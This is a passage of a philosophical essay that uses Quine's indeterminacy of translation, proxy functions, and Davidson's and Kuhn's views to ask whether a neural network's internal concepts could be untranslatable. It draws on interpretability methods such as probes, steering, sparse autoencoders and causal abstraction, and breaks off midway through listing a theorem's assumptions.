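# Could a Neural Network's Concepts Be Untranslatable? Quine, Davidson and Kuhn on Machine Ontologies

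## What it would mean for a machine's concepts to be untranslatable

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. As it learns, it comes to treat some inputs alike and others differently. It uses these groupings much as people use concepts, for example to separate spam from ordinary mail, or a question about Paris from a question about Rome. Nobody picks the groupings in advance, and training doesn't guarantee that they match distinctions people already have words for. Whether people could always put them into words is partly an empirical question about networks, but it is also an old question in philosophy. W. V. O. Quine, Donald Davidson and Thomas Kuhn disagreed about whether one language, or one scientific theory, could be untranslatable into another.

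In an imaginary case, researchers isolate one pattern in the internal numbers of a language model, a network that reads and writes text. The pattern is strong when the model processes certain mathematical proofs, musical passages and social exchanges. When the researchers strengthen it, the model's word choice and planning shift in the same way every time, and when they suppress it, the shift disappears. They can measure and control the pattern, but they cannot say what it stands for. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical case much like this one in *Xeno-Interpretability*, in arguing that models may hold distinctions for which people have no adequate concept.

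A machine's concept can differ from human concepts and still be translatable. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) cites an image classifier that had learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. The classifier didn't group things as people do, but we can translate its "wolf" as "snow".

### Activations and representations

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer, or successive stage of calculation, while it processes an input. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the long lists of numbers between the words that go in and the words that come out. A direction is another list of the same length. Researchers measure how strongly an activation points along a direction by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. For example, the activation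 (2, 0, 1) and the direction (1, 0, 3) give a score of 2 + 0 + 3 = 5, though real lists can have thousands of entries. Researchers can raise the score by adding a positive multiple of the direction to the activation, which they call steering.

Most patterns one could pick out in a network's activations mean nothing. Any set of possible activations counts as a property in the mathematical sense, and N possible activations allow 2<sup>N</sup> such sets, so twenty allow more than a million. A representation is an internal pattern that tracks some feature of the input or the world and that the network uses in later computation. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, likewise reserves the word for patterns that stand for something, such as Paris or cats. A network's ontology consists of the things, properties and relations that its representations distinguish.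 A pattern that the network doesn't use in later computation poses no problem of translation, because it isn't a representation.

Researchers usually start looking for a representation with a probe, a simple formula fitted to predict some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is true, from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) cites earlier work by Park and colleagues for the point that a direction can carry information about a variable without affecting the output.

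To test whether an activation pattern affects a model's output, researchers change the pattern and leave everything else alone. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example. Researchers asked Claude to think of a sport silently and then name it. Just before the answer, their reading of the activations gave "soccer", and Claude answered soccer. That match alone doesn't show that the pattern affected the answer, so they replaced the soccer pattern with an equally strong rugby pattern, and Claude named rugby. In another test, the prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Replacing the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

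Both examples begin from words that people already know. So does a probe, because someone has to decide beforehand what it should predict. Finding a nameless direction would require another method, and one candidate is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large set. It does this without a list of human concepts to guide it. The largest set that Anthropic extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried the approach on an open model, Llama 3.1. They could find features and steer with them, but the effects depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context. A direction that reliably changes behaviour, as in the imaginary case, may therefore be harder to find than the best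 demonstrations suggest.

### What counts as a translation

A translation manual is a rule that assigns an expression of one system to each expression or state of another. For a network, it would pair each representation with a phrase in, say, English. The phrase is a good translation if a person who understands it can sort cases as the network does, including new ones, and can see what follows from how a case is sorted.

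Predicting a network's behavior does not require translating its concepts. Pierucci and colleagues imagine an intervention that makes the first and fifteenth words of a reply more likely to contain the letter "a". Anyone could state, test and predict that effect without knowing what distinction, if any, the network was drawing.

Labelling a feature is different from interpreting it. The label "Direction 4,012" identifies a pattern without explaining what it means, a distinction Pierucci and colleagues draw between designation and interpretation. An English label can be almost as uninformative. Nobody can inspect millions of features by hand, so researchers have a language model write the labels. The model reads samples of text on which a feature is active and proposes a description. It then uses that description to predict where the feature will be active in other text, and the label's score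 is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Ronge and colleagues stress that such a label is based entirely on when the feature is active and doesn't directly describe what the feature does. Some Anthropic researchers have advised treating these labels as hypotheses.

A word can even get a model to behave as intended without telling people what the concept is. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added one invented word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a small model. They trained only the list of numbers that stood for that word, until asking for an answer of that kind produced answers one sentence long. They then asked the model for synonyms, and one of its suggestions was "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median reply of Gemini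 2.5 Flash, a different and larger model, fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym. The concept itself was translatable, since they had built it to mean a one-sentence answer, but an English reader would never have got that meaning from "lack".

A network's weights are the numbers that training fixes and that determine every later calculation. Anyone with a full list of them, and of the operations that use them, could in principle work out each output by hand without understanding the network's concepts. Similarly, an English speaker could have a full list of the air pressures at a microphone during a Finnish sentence without knowing what the sentence means.

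Ronge and colleagues borrow a two-part test from Freiesleben that can be used to check a proposed translation. A part of a network represents a concept if it becomes active when instances of the concept appear in the input, and if manipulating it changes the role that the concept plays in the output. For example, a part that represents addition should be active whenever the network adds, and removing it should make the network add incorrectly. Because the test starts from a human concept, it can only support or undermine a particular proposal. Even if every concept tried so far fails, the right one may be one that nobody has thought of yet.

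### Four grades of failure

People use "untranslatable" for situations that differ a great deal in seriousness. In order of severity:

1. No single word exists for the concept.
2. Only a very long description exists.
3. A description exists, but no human could learn to use the concept.
4. Nothing in a human language could state it.

Missing words are common and mostly harmless. Russian speakers have to choose between *goluboy*, a lighter blue, and *siniy*, a darker one, where English speakers can say "blue" for both. English speakers can still see the difference and say "light blue". When a gap becomes a nuisance, people coin a word for it, such as "doomscrolling".

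Gaps of this kind can make a network look stranger than it is. The tool behind the soccer experiment links each internal pattern to one entry in the model's vocabulary, and Anthropic estimates that these word-linked patterns account for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. The rest may still be translatable. The full paper on the experiments, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, acknowledges that the basic method finds only concepts that fit a single vocabulary entry, while many important concepts take several.

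The feminine nouns of German are an example of a concept with only a long description. Rules of thumb cover part of the vocabulary, but for much of the rest a learner needs a dictionary. The phrase "the nouns that Germans use with *die*" is short, but it only points to the speakers' habit. "The inputs that activate this direction" is unhelpful for the same reason. German children still master the category, so a concept can be learnable even if its description is long. For a real network, some description of this sort always exists in principle. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a layer has only finitely many possible states, and a list could name every state in which the pattern is present. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, but add that the list might be too long for any practical science.

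An unlearnable concept is different from an untranslatable one. Suppose an email falls under some concept when a weighted sum of 4,000 measurements of it passes a threshold. The formula fits on a few pages, and a patient person with a calculator could apply it to one email in a day or so. But that person might never learn to recognise the cases, or to reason with the concept as people reason with "polite" or "urgent". We could find out only by having people try, since the fact that someone lacks a concept now is weak evidence that they can't learn it. Rane and colleagues note that young children who watch the same amount of liquid go into a short glass and a tall one believe that the tall glass holds more. These children lack the adult concept of volume, but they later acquire it.

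Kuhn insisted that learning a new language is different from translating it into one's own, and that being able to learn it doesn't guarantee being able to translate it. A newcomer who becomes fluent may find that their native language has no phrase yet for what the new words mean. If enough speakers of their native language learned the concept too, they could adopt the foreign word.

Languages grow, so a concept belongs to the last grade, the inexpressible, only if no present or future vocabulary could express it. It would also have to be unlearnable, because people who had learned it could coin a word for it. Any real network has a finite list of states, so whether its concepts could be inexpressible depends largely on whether producing that list would count as stating the concept.

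These grades apply to one concept at a time and don't measure how much of a whole system fails to translate. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) calls failure complete when no significant range of sentences in one language can be translated into another, and partial when some range can be translated and some cannot. A network with one inexpressible feature among millions of ordinary ones would be a partial failure, however severe the failure of that one feature was.

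### No translation, or too many

The worry so far has been that a machine's concepts might have no translation. They might instead have several equally good translations that are incompatible with one another. Sankey (1991), in *Incommensurability and the indeterminacy of translation*, separates these two problems because Kuhn had at times linked them. Quine held that there are many acceptable translations between languages, while Kuhn held that between certain theories there is, strictly speaking, none.

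Networks offer simple examples of surplus. Researchers can find a direction for formality by taking the difference between a model's activations on formal and informal prompts. If steering with this direction makes the model's replies more formal, it is natural to say that it represents formality. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a large model also has many idle directions, along which a push doesn't change the output. If *v* is the steering direction and *n* is any idle one, *v* + *n* has the same effect on behaviour as *v*. Judging by behaviour alone, infinitely many directions could therefore equally be said to represent formality.

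The word-linked patterns in Claude leave a similar choice open. There are more of them than there are numbers in an activation, so the same activation can break down into words in more than one way. Suppose three arrows on a flat map stand for a step east, (1, 0), a step north, (0, 1), and a diagonal step, (1, 1). A traveller at the point (1, 1) could have gone east and north or gone diagonally, and the position does not settle which. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* limits the choice by allowing only combinations of a few patterns, with a cut-off it describes as somewhat arbitrary. Both examples concern rival directions or rival breakdowns of an activation, which are not yet the incompatible English translations Quine had in mind.

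Shortage and surplus also differ in what they assume. Sankey observes that saying every available translation falls short assumes there is a meaning that a perfect translation would preserve. On Quine's view, the rival translations are equally correct, because there is nothing beyond the facts of verbal behaviour for them to be right or wrong about. For the nameless direction, a shortage means that it has a definite content people cannot put into words, while a surplus means that people could put it into words in several conflicting ways and that there is no answer to which one is correct.

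Quine argued that incompatible translation manuals can fit all possible behavioural evidence, with no further fact to decide between them. Davidson identified a conceptual scheme (a way of dividing the world into kinds) with a set of languages that translate into one another. He concluded that nobody could be in a position to judge that others had concepts radically different from our own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn's later work traced the failure of translation to small groups of terms that define one another and sort the same objects into kinds that cut across ours.

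## Quine's argument that many translations fit all the evidence

Quine set out his case in 1960, in the second chapter of *Word and Object*. He imagined a linguist trying to translate a language that no outsider has ever learned and that has no related language to compare it with. The only evidence is what happens around the speakers and how they respond. Quine called this task radical translation. He used it to ask how much of what we call meaning shows up in behaviour, which is hard to see when we habitually rely on existing translations. In *Replies* (1968), his answers to a group of critics, he complained that one of them had misread it as advice for fieldwork.

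### What behaviour can settle

A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "There's a rabbit" as a guess. To test it, the linguist has to ask questions as well as listen. Suppose the language has one-word sentences for "Animal" and "Rabbit". A speaker who sees a rabbit might say either one, but not both at once. Someone who only listened couldn't learn that speakers would accept "Animal" whenever they say "Rabbit". The linguist therefore asks "Gavagai?" in many situations and notes whether the speaker agrees, disagrees or does neither.

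This assumes that the linguist can recognise yes and no. Suppose the usual replies are "Evet" and "Yok". The linguist can repeat people's own remarks back to them, and whichever reply regularly follows is probably "yes". In *Replies*, Quine gave this guess the same status as the linguist's later guesses about words. He added that a language need not have one fixed word for agreement, since French uses "si" instead of "oui" after a negative question.

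Quine used yes and no answers to define a crude notion of meaning that depends only on behaviour. A stimulation is a short stretch of input to the senses, such as the changing pattern of light on the eyes over a second or two. It prompts agreement with a sentence if a speaker who would have said no to the sentence just before the stimulation would say yes just after. The stimulus meaning of a sentence, for one speaker at one time, consists of two sets, the stimulations that would prompt the speaker to agree with the sentence and those that would prompt the speaker to disagree. Quine defined it in terms of stimulations rather than objects such as rabbits because a good enough fake rabbit would prompt the same answer as a real one.

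Background knowledge can make a sentence's stimulus meaning differ from its ordinary meaning. Perhaps the locals know of a fly that hovers near rabbits. They agree to "Gavagai?" when they see the fly above a twitch in the grass, while the linguist, who doesn't know this, sees only a fly and some grass. The difference is much greater for the English sentence "Bachelor". Two people who understand the word in the same way will agree to it when they see different faces, because they have different friends.

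Quine therefore singled out observation sentences, whose stimulus meanings hardly vary from speaker to speaker. "Red" is a very good example, and "Rabbit" and "The tide is out" are good enough. He thought a linguist could translate these with only the ordinary risk of generalising from samples. If the stimulus meanings of "Gavagai" and "There's a rabbit" don't roughly match, a linguist who translates one as the other has made a mistake.

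The linguist can also identify some logical words by questioning speakers. If adding a certain particle to any short sentence turns agreement into disagreement and vice versa, the particle means "not". If people accept a compound sentence exactly when they accept both its parts, the linking word means "and". Even without being able to translate either of two sentences, the linguist can discover that one speaker gives both the same answer in every situation, as an English speaker does with "Bachelor" and "Unmarried man".

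### From sentences to words

A language has infinitely many sentences, and these methods cover only a small share of them. To translate the rest, the linguist cuts utterances into recurring pieces, treats them as words, and pairs them with English words and rules of grammar. Quine called these pairings analytical hypotheses. They must agree with everything the questioning has established, but they also generate translations for countless sentences that the questioning has no bearing on.

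"Gavagai" shows the difficulty once we treat it as a word and not a whole sentence. It may apply to rabbits, to rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life, or to undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on its rabbit. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are a rabbit stage and some undetached rabbit parts, so the speaker would answer "Gavagai?" the same way in all three cases. Pointing doesn't help, because a finger aimed at a rabbit is also aimed at a part and a stage.

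The linguist's obvious next step is to touch the rabbit's ear, then its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. If the speaker says yes, gavagais seem to be whole rabbits, since an ear and a foot are different parts. But the linguist has to ask in the local language, using a phrase they have already chosen to translate as "is the same as". A rival linguist could translate that phrase as "belongs to the same animal as". The speaker's yes would then also be correct if gavagais were rabbit parts, because the ear and the foot belong to one animal. To rule out rabbit stages, the linguist might point at the rabbit at noon and again at five past, but the rival could then translate the phrase as "is a stage of the same animal as".

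The rival linguist must also reinterpret counting. When two rabbits are in view, a speaker who answers "two" seems to be counting rabbits, since there are many more than two rabbit parts. The rival linguist must translate the answer as "parts of two animals", and make similar changes to plurals, articles and pronouns. Quine held that a linguist could always make enough such changes for a rival manual to fit everything the speakers say and would say if asked. He called the result the inscrutability of reference. Speakers' behaviour determines a translation for the sentence "Gavagai" but doesn't determine what the word refers to.

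Nobody has written out two complete manuals of this sort for a real language. Quine explained that this would mean redoing the whole translation from the start, without help from the established version. In his 1968 essay *Ontological Relativity*, he gave a small real example from Japanese. The phrase for five oxen contains a numeral, a classifier used for animals, and a third word. We can take the third word to mean "ox" and treat the classifier as a kind of ending on the numeral. Or we can take it to mean "cattle", as a name for a sort of stuff, and read the phrase as "five head of cattle". Both readings give a total of five oxen. Calvo Garzon (1999), in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, warns that examples like this make Quine's claim look trivial, because they depend on a device that one language has and the other lacks. Quine meant the claim to hold even between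 two speakers of the same language.

### The argument from below and the argument from above

The rabbit example is an argument from below, meaning that it starts with the parts of sentences. It doesn't challenge the translation of whole sentences, since "There's a rabbit" and "There's a rabbit stage" are true on exactly the same occasions. Indeterminacy of translation is the larger claim that two manuals can fit all possible behaviour and still give conflicting translations of whole sentences, perhaps so different that one is true and the other false. In *Replies*, Quine preferred to avoid the notion of sameness of meaning and say that each translator would reject the other's translation.

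Calvo Garzon says that Quine, in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation* (1970), denied that "gavagai" proves the indeterminacy of sentences, though many readers take it to. Quine based that indeterminacy on the way scientific theories go beyond their evidence, which is known as the argument from above. He thought that all the observations anyone could ever make would still leave several incompatible physical theories tied as the best.

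A standard example from the philosophy of physics shows how such a tie would carry over to translation. Suppose every measurement fits both a theory on which space is curved and a theory on which space is flat but an undetectable force stretches all measuring rods alike. Now suppose we have translated foreign physicists' observation sentences, such as their reports of what a rod reads, and want to know which theory they hold. We could translate their theoretical sentences as describing either curved space or flat space with the force. If both translations preserve every reading the physicists would accept, their observations give us no reason to prefer either.

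This argument needs more than two theories that fit the evidence equally well. Translators can also see which theoretical sentences the foreigners infer from which others, and a rival manual has to preserve all of those inferences. In the example it plausibly can, since talk of curved space can be systematically converted into talk of flat space and forces. Quine's claim extends far beyond this example, and he supported it with general considerations about how little of a language is tied to observation. Nick Bostrom, in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, argues that indeterminacy is in one sense a matter of degree, and that the degree is probably not very high.

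The two arguments may not be as independent as Quine thought. Calvo Garzon reports that Robert Kirk believed that if reference is inscrutable, then the translation of sentences is indeterminate. Kirk denied that sentence translation is indeterminate, so he rejected inscrutable reference too. Someone persuaded by the rabbit example could accept the same entailment and conclude instead that sentence translation is indeterminate.

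### A proxy function for the days of the week

According to Reynolds in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, Quine's favourite argument for the inscrutability of reference uses a proxy function, a one-to-one rule that assigns each object a partner. We let every name refer to the partner of its old object, then adjust every predicate to match. The argument doesn't depend on the rabbit example or on any peculiarity of grammar.

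In a small language whose only subject is the seven days of the week, we can pair each day with the next one, with Sunday paired with Monday. We then let each day's name refer to the paired day, so "Monday" refers to Tuesday and "Saturday" refers to Sunday. If we changed nothing else, many truths would become falsehoods. "Saturday is a weekend day" would still be true, because Sunday is also a weekend day, but "Sunday is a weekend day" would be about Monday and so false.

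So the predicates have to apply to different days as well. "Weekend day" now applies to Sunday and Monday, the partners of Saturday and Sunday. "Earlier in the week than" now follows the order from Tuesday to Monday instead of Monday to Sunday. "Today", which works like a name, now refers to the day after someone says it.

| Sentence | Ordinary reading | Shifted reading | Truth value on both |
|---|---|---|---|
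| Sunday is a weekend day | Sunday is one of Saturday and Sunday | Monday is one of Sunday and Monday | True |
| Wednesday is a weekend day | Wednesday is one of Saturday and Sunday | Thursday is one of Sunday and Monday | False |
| Tuesday is earlier in the week than Sunday | Tuesday precedes Sunday, counting from Monday | Wednesday precedes Monday, counting from Tuesday | True |
| Today is Friday (spoken on a Friday) | Friday is Friday | Saturday is Saturday | True |

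The last row matters for radical translation because a linguist could not use a calendar to tell the shifted reading from the ordinary one. Speakers agree to "Today is Friday" only on Fridays, and the shifted reading also makes them right to do so.

We write *f* for the proxy function, so *f*(Monday) = Tuesday. To see why every sentence keeps its truth value, we start with a simple sentence of the form "*a* is P".

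1. On the ordinary reading, the sentence is true exactly when the day that *a* names is in the set of days to which P applies.
2. On the shifted reading, *a* names the partner of that day, and P applies to the partners of the days in that set.
3. Different days have different partners, so the partner of a day is in the shifted set exactly when the day itself was in the original set. The sentence is therefore true on both readings or false on both.
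4. Sentences about two days, such as "*a* is earlier than *b*" or "*a* is the same day as *b*", work in the same way, with pairs of days in place of single days.
5. "Not", "and" and "or" depend only on whether the sentences they join are true, so they pass the agreement on to longer sentences.
6. "Every day" and "some day" also pass it on, because the partners of the seven days are the seven days again, with none missing. If some day is P on the ordinary reading, its partner is P on the shifted reading, and the reverse.

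Any one-to-one pairing of the days would have worked, and there are 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040 of them, including the one that leaves each day where it is. Adding more vocabulary doesn't reduce the number. If we introduce "payday" for Friday, it refers to Saturday on the shifted reading. Insisting that "Monday" refers to Monday doesn't help either, because we can reinterpret "refers to" along with everything else so that the sentence comes out true.

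In one special case, the predicates don't need to change. Suppose the language has only the seven names and the relation "is the day after". Tuesday is the day after Monday, and if we move both days forward by one, Wednesday is the day after Tuesday. Because the days of the week form a cycle, shifting them all by any number from one to six preserves this relation. A student could know every truth in this language, and understand "the day after" as we do, and still have seven equally good candidates for what "Monday" names.

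This ambiguity is easy to remove if the student also learns which two days are the weekend. Only one of the seven candidates then remains, because the only rotation of the week that keeps Saturday and Sunday on the same two days is the one that leaves every day in place. This works because we held the meaning of "weekend day" fixed. Quine's general argument allows any predicate to be reinterpreted, so adding another predicate cannot resolve the ambiguity. To resist the argument, one has to explain what fixes the meaning of at least some predicates.

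The weekday example also confirms how limited the argument from below is, because a translator who used the shifted reading would never disagree with the ordinary translator about whether a whole sentence was true.

### Evans on predication

The philosopher Gareth Evans objected that rival schemes of reference fail when we consider how words combine. Suppose the locals see a brown rabbit with one white foot and deny that it is a white gavagai. We would expect this if "gavagai" means "rabbit", but not if it means "undetached rabbit part", because the white foot is a white rabbit part. The rival translator can reply that the local word for "white" means "belongs to a white animal". But the locals also use that word for huts and stones, so the translator has to give it one meaning beside "gavagai" and another elsewhere.

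A manual with enough special clauses would still fit the behaviour. Whether the clauses count against it depends on what a manual is for. If it only has to predict which sentences people accept, the clauses are only an inconvenience. Evans wanted a theory of meaning also to explain how people who have met a word in some sentences understand it in new ones. One meaning for "white" explains this better than a list of exceptions does. According to Calvo Garzon, Evans and later Crispin Wright held that, under certain conditions, simplicity is a sign of truth in a theory of meaning. Quine had granted that linguists prefer to translate a short word as "rabbit" rather than "rabbit part", but he regarded this as a sensible working habit and denied that it was a law about speech.

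Evans has a good case against undetached rabbit parts but a weaker one against proxy functions. The weekday shift treats all predicates by one rule and needs no special clause for any combination of words. Calvo Garzon likewise proposes a rival scheme designed to be as simple in structure as the ordinary one. A critic would therefore need a different objection, for example that "Sunday or Monday" is a less natural grouping than "Saturday or Sunday". David Lewis argued in roughly this way about properties in general.

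### Chomsky's charge and Quine's answer

The linguist Noam Chomsky saw nothing special about translation in this respect. Physicists also go beyond their data, adopting the best theory they can find and treating it as true until they find a better one, and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about electrons. Chomsky asked why linguists, alone among scientists, should be forbidden a tentative theory, and ended with a question that Quine quotes in *Replies*: "But why should all of this occasion any surprise or concern?"

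Quine agreed that translation is like physics up to a point. Rival translation manuals can fit all possible verbal behaviour, just as rival physical theories can fit all possible observations. But he called the indeterminacy of translation "parallel but additional". He argued that if we knew the whole truth about nature, including what no one could observe, we would know which theory of electrons was right but still not which manual was right, because the rival manuals would fit all the truths about nature.

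Two rival theories of electrons disagree about how the world is arranged, even if no experiment could reveal which arrangement is real. But a linguist who translates "gavagai" as "rabbit" and one who translates it as "rabbit stage" can agree about every particle in the speaker's body and in the rabbit. *On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation* (2005) divides Quine's thesis into two claims: that conflicting translations can fit all observable data, and that there is no fact about which of them is correct. Chomsky's comparison with physics does not refute the first claim, but Quine needs the second to show that translation differs from physics.

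His answer shows that he was doing more than repeating a commonplace about evidence, but it doesn't establish the second claim. The whole truth about nature includes what happens in people's heads and what caused them to speak as they do, and someone who thinks that speakers really mean rabbits will expect to find the deciding fact there. Many people would trust a bilingual to know the right translation, and Quine allowed that a bilingual's way of matching sentences might correspond to some state of the nerves. But he argued that another bilingual could match the sentences differently while speaking both languages exactly alike. This shows that behaviour in the two languages doesn't settle which translation is right, but something in a speaker's head could still favour rabbits over rabbit stages.

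Other critics have relied more heavily on bilinguals. Yancey (2000) recounts in *Indeterminacy and Translatability* that Jerrold Katz accepted Quine's conclusion for radical translation but denied that it applied to ordinary translation, where linguists can ask native bilinguals whether two expressions have the same sense. Yancey objects that some pairs of languages have no native bilinguals. Nobody grew up speaking both English and ancient Chinese, and it might be impossible to raise a bilingual child among beings who communicated by microwaves, if their biology was too different from ours. Quine's more basic objection would have been that two bilinguals who matched expressions differently could each be confident of being right.

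### What follows for machines

An image classifier is in some ways easier for a linguist to study than a person is. Researchers can show it any picture they like, repeat the test exactly and record the label every time. The pictures that would get the label "wolf" correspond to the stimulations that would prompt a speaker to agree to "Wolf?". Researchers can use ordinary generalisation from samples to find out whether people would group the same pictures together, and that question has a right answer. The further question of whether "wolf" refers to wolves or to wolf stages hardly arises, because a classifier that only outputs labels has no plurals, pronouns or phrase for "is the same as". A rival translator therefore has no grammar in which to make the compensating changes.

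A language model does have that grammar, because it writes English. Rival translation manuals are therefore possible for its word "rabbit", but they are equally possible for a neighbour's, as Quine accepted. When people share our language, we translate each of their words as itself, and this works so well that we don't notice we are translating. Quine thought a perverse translator could still attribute strange views to a neighbour without contradicting anything the neighbour would ever say. His argument therefore gives no reason to think a machine's words are harder to interpret than a person's.

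Quine's thesis also gives no reason to think that a machine has concepts we couldn't translate. George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, explains the thesis as the denial that there is one uniquely correct way to understand another person's sentences, which means that more than one translation is acceptable. Quine was suspicious of the idea that others lack the means to express something we can. He considered how one might translate "Neutrinos lack mass" into the language of people who have no physics. A translator would have to invent words, and would probably complain that the speakers lacked the concepts. Quine agreed with this complaint except for its suggestion that there is a meaning, independent of any language, which English captures and theirs misses. A claim that a network has captured a meaning which English misses would also assume that meanings exist independently of any language.

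Quine did allow for real differences in how people sort things. He cited islanders who are said to call pelicans their half-brothers. They have a short sentence that they accept when they see either a half-brother or a pelican, but apparently none as short for half-brothers alone. English has a short sentence for half-brothers alone, but none as short that covers both. This difference is a fact about behaviour, and we can describe it in English with a slightly longer phrase. The imaginary pattern that responds to proofs, music and social exchanges might be a difference of the same kind that needs a much longer description.

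The thesis affects how literally we can take reports of what a machine thinks. In *Replies*, Quine endorsed Gilbert Harman's point that we can report what foreign speakers believe only relative to a choice of translation. If that is right, "the model believes that there is a rabbit" also tacitly depends on a translation manual, and a different manual might yield a different belief. In practice, this would usually matter only if the rival manuals disagreed about something we cared about, and manuals that differ only by a proxy function never disagree about whole sentences.

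Writers on AI have mostly used the rabbit example to make a more modest point about evidence. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, compares a machine that learns from labelled pictures to Quine's linguist, and treats the classifier's mix-up of wolves and snow as an example of the inscrutability of reference. The mix-up is a simpler problem, because one picture of a wolf on grass would distinguish the two meanings, whereas no picture could distinguish a rabbit from a rabbit stage. Demichelis also concludes that we can hope only for partial interpretations of such systems, never complete transparency. The snow example doesn't support that much pessimism, since researchers did find out what the machine was responding to, and Quine's own argument implies that there may be no hidden meaning for them to miss.

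Rane and colleagues use "gavagai" to argue that fluent conversation with a system like ChatGPT doesn't show that it means what we mean by the same words. They propose looking for shared conceptual structure underneath the language. Quine would have asked what makes one description of that structure the right one. Calvo Garzon raised a similar question about neural networks in 1999. The philosopher Paul Churchland had argued that a mathematical measure of similarity between networks' concepts could support a robust theory of translation. Calvo Garzon replied that the measure still allowed more than one mapping from one network to another.

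## Whether access to a network's internals settles what it represents

Quine's linguist can watch and question speakers but can't look inside their heads. The philosopher David Lewis dropped that restriction in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He imagined interpreters who know every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the state of each nerve, and must work out from those facts what he believes, wants and means. Lewis wanted Karl's beliefs stated both in his language and in ours, so a full solution would include a translation manual.

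Nobody has such complete knowledge of a person, and Lewis didn't offer this as a practical task. We come close with a neural network, so Chalmers replaces the physical facts with computational facts about the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. An interpreter can also change any of the network's numbers and run it again, which nobody can do with a person.

Access to a network's internals reveals differences that its behaviour does not. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 small networks that learned to track whether the number of 1s so far in a string of 0s and 1s was odd. All 30 got every answer right, but the smallest group of units that reliably carried this information had two members in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The answers alone could not have shown this difference. Whether such evidence settles what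 the units represent depends on what makes a pattern stand for one thing rather than another.

### Information and use

Most philosophical theories of content appeal to information, to use, or to both. On an information-based account, a pattern represents whatever it correlates with under the right conditions, such as those of training or evolution. Some cells in the visual system fire when an edge at a certain angle is in view, so they represent such edges. On a use-based account, a pattern represents whatever the processing and behaviour it drives are directed at. If amplifying a pattern makes a model talk about cats, that is some evidence that the pattern represents cats.

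Probes provide evidence that a network's activations carry certain information, and steering provides evidence that the network uses it. Chalmers describes a case with both kinds of evidence. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello and fitted probes that read the position of the pieces from its activations. When they changed an activation so that the probe read a white piece on a square instead of a black one, the network made moves that suited the altered board.

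Each account is incomplete. The information account works well for edges but less well for addition or democracy, and it has trouble with mistakes. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge and sometimes to other bridges. It might represent the Golden Gate Bridge and occasionally misfire, or it might represent a wider class of bridges and be right every time. We can't tell which from a list of everything that activates it. The use account supports the first reading, because amplifying the feature makes Claude talk obsessively about the Golden Gate Bridge. But the use account has a problem too. Another feature is active when the model flatters people, and Chalmers points out that someone can be a flatterer without having the concept of flattery. The feature may therefore help make the model flatter without representing flattery.

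Even together, the two accounts don't distinguish rabbits from rabbit stages, or the days of the week from their partners under a proxy function, because the correlations and behaviour fit either interpretation equally well. The relevant facts may also not all be internal. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the lakes hold a liquid that looks like water but has a different chemistry. A person there could be internally just like one of us and still mean something else by "water". Chalmers suggests giving the interpreter facts about the environment too, or settling for contents such as "the clear liquid around here".

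Researchers who study neural networks usually ask more modest questions, such as whether a model keeps track of who gave what to whom. Full access to the model's internals might seem enough to answer at least those.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a precise way to test whether a network both contains information and uses it. A researcher writes an algorithm that people can follow and checks whether the network's internal states behave like the algorithm's intermediate results. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked how much a successful match proves.

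One of their tasks involves two pairs of items. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, checks whether the right pair does, and compares the two results. These intermediate results are the algorithm's variables.

The test is called an interchange intervention. Suppose the algorithm receives circle, circle, square, square. Both pairs match, so the answer is yes. On a second input, circle, star, square, square, the left pair doesn't match. If we copy that left-pair result into the first run, only one pair now counts as matching, so the answer becomes no. We then run the network on both inputs, copy the part of the activation that supposedly holds the left-pair result from the second run into the first, and see whether the network's answer also becomes no. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps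 on which the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's.

Researchers have to decide which part of the activation to copy, but networks often spread a variable over many neurons. An alignment map reversibly converts the activation into a new list of equally many numbers. Researchers let some of the new numbers stand for the variable, swap those, and convert the result back into an activation. The simplest map leaves the activation as it is. A linear map makes each new number a weighted sum of the old ones. A non-linear map can be any reversible rule, and in practice it is another neural network. Researchers usually choose the kind of map and then train it so that the swaps produce the expected outputs.

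### Why an unrestricted map proves nothing

Sutter and colleagues proved that if any reversible map is allowed, a perfect match always exists between a network and any algorithm for the task it performs. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
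3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would produce it without a tie.
4. The network is large enough to give every variable its own neuron, in the right order, and still have a spare neuron in each layer.
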